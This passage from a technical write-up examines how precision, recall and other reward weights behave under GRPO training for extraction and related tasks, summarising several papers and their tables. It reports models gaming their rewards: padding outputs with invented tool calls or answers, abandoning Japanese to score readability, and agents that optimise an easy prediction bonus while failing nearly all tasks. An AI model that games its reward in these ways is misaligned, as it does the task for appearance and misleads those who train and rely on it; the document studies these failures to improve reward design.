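| Plain average | 55.3 | 26.2 | 32.8 |
| F1 | 53.2 | 32.5 | 37.5 |
| F1.25 | 49.0 | 35.8 | 38.6 |
| F2 | 43.6 | 35.5 | 36.7 |
| Recall alone | 25.5 | 35.7 | 26.4 |

The rewards put more emphasis on recall from top to bottom, and precision falls at every step. Recall rises until beta reaches 1.25 and then stops rising. The model apparently couldn't satisfy many more rubrics than that, so weighting recall more heavily only made its answers less precise.

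The plain average and F1 differ in how they weight gains in precision and recall. Before training, precision was about twice as high as recall. At those scores, a one-point gain in recall raises F1 about four times as much as a one-point gain in precision, because van Rijsbergen built diminishing returns into the F-score. Either gain raises the average by the same amount, so a model trained on the average can make up for poor recall with high precision, as Ryu and colleagues observed.

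Under the F1 reward, the model's win rate against the original was 68.0%, compared with 3.1% for recall alone. The paper's headline win-rate comparison uses a baseline of 10.6%, from a more elaborate recall reward that adds rubrics during training. The headline F1 gain, from 28.8% to 38.6%, starts from the same recall reward, and the 38.6% comes from the run with a beta of 1.25. It isn't clear whether a beta of 1 or 1.25 is better. With a different judging prompt, a beta of 1.25 won more often on the medical test set (89.3% against 84.8%), but a beta of 1 won more often on HealthBench, another set of medical questions (88.6% against 84.6%).

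The grader's method of measuring precision mattered at least as much as beta. Ryu and colleagues trained four models with a beta of 1, each with a different measure of precision in the reward, and then scored them all the same way. Precision ranged from 35.1% to 53.2%, a wider gap than the one between the plain average and F2. When the grader judged necessity directly instead of sharing out credits, F1 was almost the same (36.9% against 37.5%), but the win rate was 44.0% instead of 68.0%.

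In the factuality experiment, raising the detail weight from 0.01 to 0.1 increased supported and unsupported claims by about a third each, and precision barely changed, from 67.1% to 67.0%. Between these two runs, the responses mainly became longer and less relevant, although Chen and colleagues say the detail term gives a controlled trade-off between precision and detail.

### Weights that made little difference

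Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MedCaseAgent*, built a system that writes medical case reports from clinical notes and images. They used GRPO to train its planner, which decides what goes in each section and searches for related literature. The planner's output is a structured plan, so it is closer to a record than free text is, but the reward has six terms and none of them is simply precision or recall. The nearest to recall is a term for covering the patient's facts and the required sections. Chu and colleagues repeated the training from the same checkpoint with five sets of weights:

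| Weights | Weight on coverage | Patient facts covered (%) | Average of four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.20 | 86.3 | 71.7 |
| All terms equal | 0.17 | 85.1 | 70.9 |
| More on retrieval | 0.10 | 84.8 | 71.0 |
| More on quality and images | 0.10 | 83.3 | 70.7 |
| No reward for finding the source article | 0.25 | 84.3 | 69.8 |

Halving the weight on coverage lowered coverage by 1.5 to 3 points. But the run with the highest weight on coverage also had lower coverage than the default, so raising the weight doesn't always raise coverage. Tripling the weight on images raised the score for image placement by only half a point.

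The reward terms probably don't compete much. A planner can cover every fact, place every image and search the literature well in the same plan, whereas precision and recall often conflict. Sun and colleagues also found that small changes in the weights made little difference. These stable results don't mean that a precision weight can be chosen carelessly.

### What changes with a fixed schema

Where precision and recall did compete, the size of the output generally followed the balance:

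| Task | Change in the reward | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry tool calls | F1 → recall alone | 3.1 → 18.3 calls |
| Medical answers | F1 → recall alone | Length 3,533 → 9,195 |
| Questions with several answers | Penalty weight 0.8 → 0.2 | About one answer → long lists |
| Factual answers | Detail weight 0.01 → 0.1 | 46 → 61 claims |

In all four tasks, the model could keep adding to its output, whereas a record of single-value fields has a fixed number of places to fill. On the twelve-field invoice, even Output B, which fills every field, has a precision of 67%, compared with 20% in the chemistry experiment. Precision would be lower on a form where most fields should be blank. If only ten of 100 fields had available values, filling every field would give a precision of at most 10%.

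Lists inside a record don't have this limit. A model can add line items, names or addresses much as it adds tool calls, so the chemistry result applies better to these lists than to the due date. A developer who raises the weight on recall because a model misses line items should check whether the model has begun to repeat or invent them.

Rewarding precision alone would probably also go wrong in extraction, but it would more likely lead to missing fields than to padding. The factuality model could raise its score by adding easy facts about a related subject. An extraction model can't, because the schema determines what it has to find, and a true statement in the wrong field still counts as an error. Once it has filled the fields it is sure of, it can protect its precision only by leaving the rest blank.

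The effect also depends on the subject matter. When Ryu and colleagues trained the same model with the same kind of recall reward on science questions, precision fell by 8 points, from 41.8% to 33.5%, compared with 21 points on the medical questions. The answers grew to less than twice their original length, compared with almost four times on the medical questions. A weight that works for invoices may therefore not suit insurance claims, even with the same model and a similar schema.

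## How group-based training changes the weight that was written

Even on a single set of documents, the weight in the reward formula doesn't by itself determine how strongly precision and recall influence training. GRPO compares the rewards of the outputs for each document, removes whatever they have in common, and rescales what is left.

### What cancels within a group

An output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Adding the same amount to every reward raises the average by that amount and leaves the advantages unchanged. The ReceiptBench reward, for example, gives 0.3 for a correct blank. If every output for the twelve-field invoice correctly leaves the same four fields blank, this credit adds 4 × 0.3 ÷ 12 = 0.1 to each reward and has no effect on training. The credit matters only for fields that some outputs leave blank and others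 fill.

Penalties cancel in the same way. If every output in a group invents a purchase order number, they all lose the same amount, so even a large penalty does nothing to discourage the invention. Training can favor a blank field only if at least one output in the group leaves it blank.

Multiplying every reward by the same number has no effect either, because the standard deviation grows in proportion. As a result, a tiny reward term can have a large effect. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents on simulated household tasks in ALFWorld. The agents got a large reward for completing a task and a small one for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt at a task failed, the task rewards were identical and cancelled out. The prediction reward then accounted for most of the remaining differences, and dividing by the standard deviation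 scaled those differences up to full size.

Wang tried multiplying the prediction reward by 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The advantages reached roughly the same size in all three runs, and the agents ended up completing at most 1% of tasks while predicting their observations almost perfectly. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation returned the success rate to that of agents trained without the prediction reward.

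Something similar could happen with an unreadable invoice. Suppose none of the four outputs in a group has a correct field, but one earns a 0.01 bonus for being short. That output gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as if it had been the only correct record in the group.

### Four outputs, two rankings

Unequal variation has a less extreme effect when the reward includes both precision and recall. Suppose a model writes four records for the same document, and the precision weight is 0.7. The last two columns compare ordinary GRPO, which adds the two terms and then normalizes the total, with a method that normalizes each term before adding them with the same weights.

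| Output | Precision | Recall | Reward | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, normalizing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.780 | −1.45 | −1.32 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.914 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.838 | −0.41 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.912 | 0.91 | 1.13 |

With ordinary GRPO, the order of the rewards is the order of recall, even though precision has more than twice the weight. Recall varies much more, with a standard deviation of 0.158 compared with 0.022 for precision. One way to measure the influence of precision is

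$$\frac{\alpha\,\sigma_P}{\alpha\,\sigma_P + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma_R}$$

where the σs are the standard deviations within the group. Here this is 25%, not 70%. To give precision 70% of the influence, α would have to be about 0.94. When the terms are normalized first, Output 4 wins clearly.

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) derive how closely GRPO's advantage follows each reward term, and show that terms with more variance tend to dominate. They trained a Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its English outputs scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's in only 35.6% of comparisons. With the two rewards normalized separately, it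 preferred the trained model's in 68.8%.

The second ranking in the table isn't necessarily the right one, though. Compared with Output 2, Output 4 has 4 more points of precision and 10 fewer of recall. At a weight of 0.7, these are worth 2.8 and 3.0 points of reward, so Output 2's 0.2-point lead follows from the chosen weight. Normalizing precision and recall before weighting them makes a point of precision worth about 16 points of recall instead of 2.3, and the rate would be different on another document. The inclusion thresholds derived earlier for the weighted sum would no longer hold.

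Ichihara and colleagues prove that multiplying any one reward term by a positive number never changes their method's ranking. This is convenient if the scales are arbitrary. But if the penalty for invented fields is a separate term, raising it from 1 to 9 would have no effect, which matters most to developers who base penalties on the actual losses from errors.

### GDPO and its critics

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, developed separate normalization into a widely discussed alternative to GRPO. Their method has three steps:

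1. Normalize each reward term within the group.
2. Add the results, multiplied by their weights.
3. Normalize the totals again over the whole training batch, so that the updates stay about the same size however many terms there are.

The main argument for GDPO is that adding rewards before normalizing them loses information. Suppose one pass-or-fail reward checks that a record has no invented fields, and another checks that it has no missing ones. In a group of two, one record fails both checks. GRPO gives the other record an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one check or both. GDPO gives it 0.71 for passing one and 1.41 for passing both, before its final step.

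Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, with one reward for correct calls and another for format. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted outputs was 80.7%, compared with 76.3%. For a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's gains over GRPO were 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in format. When trained using GRPO without the standard deviation, a change that had helped Wang's agents, the smaller model produced no correctly formatted outputs.

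Separate normalization didn't make the weights behave as expected, however. In a mathematics experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers and for answers under 4,000 tokens, and the length limit was much easier to satisfy. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a set of competition problems, by at most 1.3 points under either normalization method. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better. The share of overlong answers then rose steadily as the weight fell. An extraction reward could likewise count easy terms, such as format, only when the values are good enough.

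The test closest to extraction is on image captions. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, split captions into claims and reward precision, recall and the quality of the language. With equal weights, they compared separate normalization with ordinary GRPO. DCScore measures how correct and complete a caption is:

| Training | DCScore | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.3 | 131 |
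| Adding first | 38.0 | 96 |
| Normalizing first | 52.0 | 203 |
| Normalizing first, no precision reward | 41.2 | 163 |
| Normalizing first, no recall reward | 51.8 | 152 |

Adding the rewards before normalizing them made the captions shorter and worse than before training. Precision may have varied more than recall between captions, which would have favored short, safe ones, but the paper doesn't report how much each varied. Normalizing the rewards separately wasn't enough to prevent this. In the successful runs, a caption also lost its language reward if it was less than half or more than twice as long as the reference. Without the lower limit, the average caption length fell to 80 and DCScore to 39.4.

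Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from GDPO in *DVAO*, where they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with rewards for accuracy and length. Average accuracy was 25.8% before training, 39.0% when they added the rewards before normalizing them, and 13.4% with GDPO. The GDPO model kept 97.8% of its answers within the length limit, so it had learned the easy objective at the expense of the hard one. Accuracy reached 38.8% when they normalized the rewards separately but left out GDPO's final batch step. The failure therefore seems to come from that step or from how Jiang and colleagues implemented it, although Liu and colleagues found that the same step made training more stable.

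Jiang and colleagues argue that a reward with more variance carries a stronger signal and should count for more. Their method multiplies each normalized reward by that reward's standard deviation, which undoes the normalization. Within a group, the method ranks outputs the same way a plain weighted sum does, but the advantages it computes are smaller when the rewards conflict. It reached 42.2%, so at least on this task, the size of the updates mattered even when the ranking stayed the same.

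Separate normalization also keeps a term influential after it has little room left to improve. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore multiplies each weight by the gap between the term's average and its maximum. In the four-output example, precision averages 0.93 and recall 0.70. If those outputs made up the whole batch, precision's weight would become 0.7 × 0.07 = 0.049 and recall's would become 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.09, so precision would have 35% of the influence instead of 70%. In mathematics, this method beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons, each with one training run per method.

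As the paper acknowledges, training can't always close the gap between a score and its maximum. If annotators overlooked some values, for example, even a perfect model will have a measured precision below 1, and the method will treat the difference as room for improvement.

### Groups with no signal

The model learns nothing from a group in which every output gets the same reward, as when all of them fail to parse. This can also happen with a clean invoice that the model always reads perfectly, or with a scan on which every output fails. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), on agents that operate phone apps, reports that groups in which every attempt succeeded were especially prone to this problem after training. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes logging the share of groups without useful variation, which adds almost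 no overhead and helps predict the model's final performance.

Groups with nearly equal rewards cause a different problem. Rewards of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91 produce the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the extra 0.01 comes from a quirk of fuzzy matching, the update reinforces a meaningless difference as strongly as it would a real one. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in GRPO's updates grows as the variance of the rewards shrinks.

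*EAGER*, the event-extraction method described earlier, changes the prompt to create more variation within a group. Each training prompt lists the event type to find and ten distractors, which are event types that don't occur in the text. Normally, all the outputs in a group answer the same prompt. EAGER generates four outputs per text and draws ten new distractors for each, so the choice is harder for some outputs than for others. This substantially reduced the share of groups without signal.

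With all the reward terms, average F1 was 22.54 when the whole group had the same distractors and 30.79 when the distractors varied. Without M2E2, where the baseline did unusually badly, varying the distractors raised the average from 19.4 to 28.2 with all the rewards and from 20.2 to 26.9 with only the F1 and format rewards.

These large gains may not all come from better advantages. An output can now beat the others because it had easier distractors, so part of the added variation is noise. The model also trains on four times as many sets of distractors, which could help by itself because the test prompt lists every event type in the dataset. A run that changed the distractors between training steps, but not within a group, would help separate the two explanations.

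An extraction developer could try the same idea by adding fields that are missing from the invoice to the schema, using different ones in each copy. This would also give the model more practice at leaving fields blank.

### When an empty list is the easy answer

GRPO can also push a model towards blanks when the reward looks balanced. In *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to compare a text with its source and list the phrases the source doesn't support. The right answer for a fully supported text is an empty list. The reward is 1 if the output and the reference are both empty, and otherwise it is the F1 score between the characters they mark.

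An empty list earns full marks on every supported text, whereas a model has to find the right words to earn anything on the others. Take a group of four outputs for each kind of text:

| Text | Outputs | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | Three empty lists, one marked phrase | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| Contains a hallucination | Two empty lists, one wrong phrase, one partly right | 0, 0, 0, 0.4 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |

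Marking a phrase always lowers the reward on the first text, and it raises the reward on the second only if the phrase is at least partly right. If none of the four outputs finds the hallucination, they all get 0 and nothing discourages the empty lists. Su and colleagues found that empty lists got higher advantages on average than lists with phrases in them. During GRPO training, precision stayed high while recall gradually fell.

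Lowering the reward for a correct empty list doesn't solve the problem. If that reward is 0.5, the first group gets 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and its advantages are the same as before. Su and colleagues instead halve the normalized advantages for texts without hallucinations, a method they call class-aware policy optimization.

They also tried GRPO without the standard deviation, multiplying the reward for a correct empty list by a factor γ. The table shows averages over three kinds of text:

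| Training | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.1 | 47.0 | 50.1 |
| GRPO | 64.9 | 47.3 | 54.2 |
| Class-aware policy optimization | 62.9 | 51.2 | 55.9 |
| No standard deviation, γ = 1 | 64.1 | 45.8 | 53.1 |
| No standard deviation, γ = 0.5 | 62.2 | 49.4 | 54.7 |
| No standard deviation, γ = 0.1 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 52.5 |

Class-aware optimization raised recall by 3.9 points and lowered precision by 2 points. Most of the gain in F1 came from texts written from structured data, where recall rose by 6.1 points and precision didn't fall. On summaries, F1 was slightly lower than with GRPO.

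The last three rows show the written reward working as intended. As γ falls, so does the reward for an empty list, and the model's precision drops while its recall rises. The paper's text states that a higher γ raises recall, which contradicts its results. It also concludes that this approach is worse than GRPO overall, although a γ of 0.5 gave a slightly higher F1.

Rescaling cancels completely only when it affects every reward difference within a group, as it does for a text with nothing to find. In a twelve-field record, raising the credit for correct blanks still makes them count for more relative to correct values, so the ReceiptBench weights keep their meaning within a document. The problem matters more for a schema with only one list, or for documents that often contain nothing to extract.

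### What to log

A total reward can't show a shift between precision and recall. With a precision weight of 0.7, a reward of 0.85 could mean that both are 0.85, or that precision is 0.97 and recall has fallen to 0.57. A developer should therefore log these separately throughout training:

- Precision and recall, along with how much each varies within groups. Wang logged only batch averages, so the paper can't say exactly how much of the variation came from the prediction reward.
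- The share of fields the model leaves blank, separately for fields that have a value in the document and fields that don't. A rise in the first is a rise in omissions, while a rise in the second is usually an improvement.
- The number of fields or list items per record, and the length of the longest outputs as well as the average. In the mathematics experiment by Liu and colleagues, the length reward under GRPO stayed almost perfect while the longest answers grew sharply after about 400 steps.
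- The share of groups in which all the rewards are equal or nearly so.

Output length is hard to interpret without the other measures. *EAGER*'s outputs grew steadily during training, which the paper takes as a sign that they were becoming more complete, but a model that adds false arguments also writes longer outputs. *EAGER* notes that the final training reward imperfectly predicted results on new texts, so the developer should also log precision, recall and blanks on held-out documents. A count of blanks would have helped to explain the failed ReceiptBench run with the 2-billion-parameter model.
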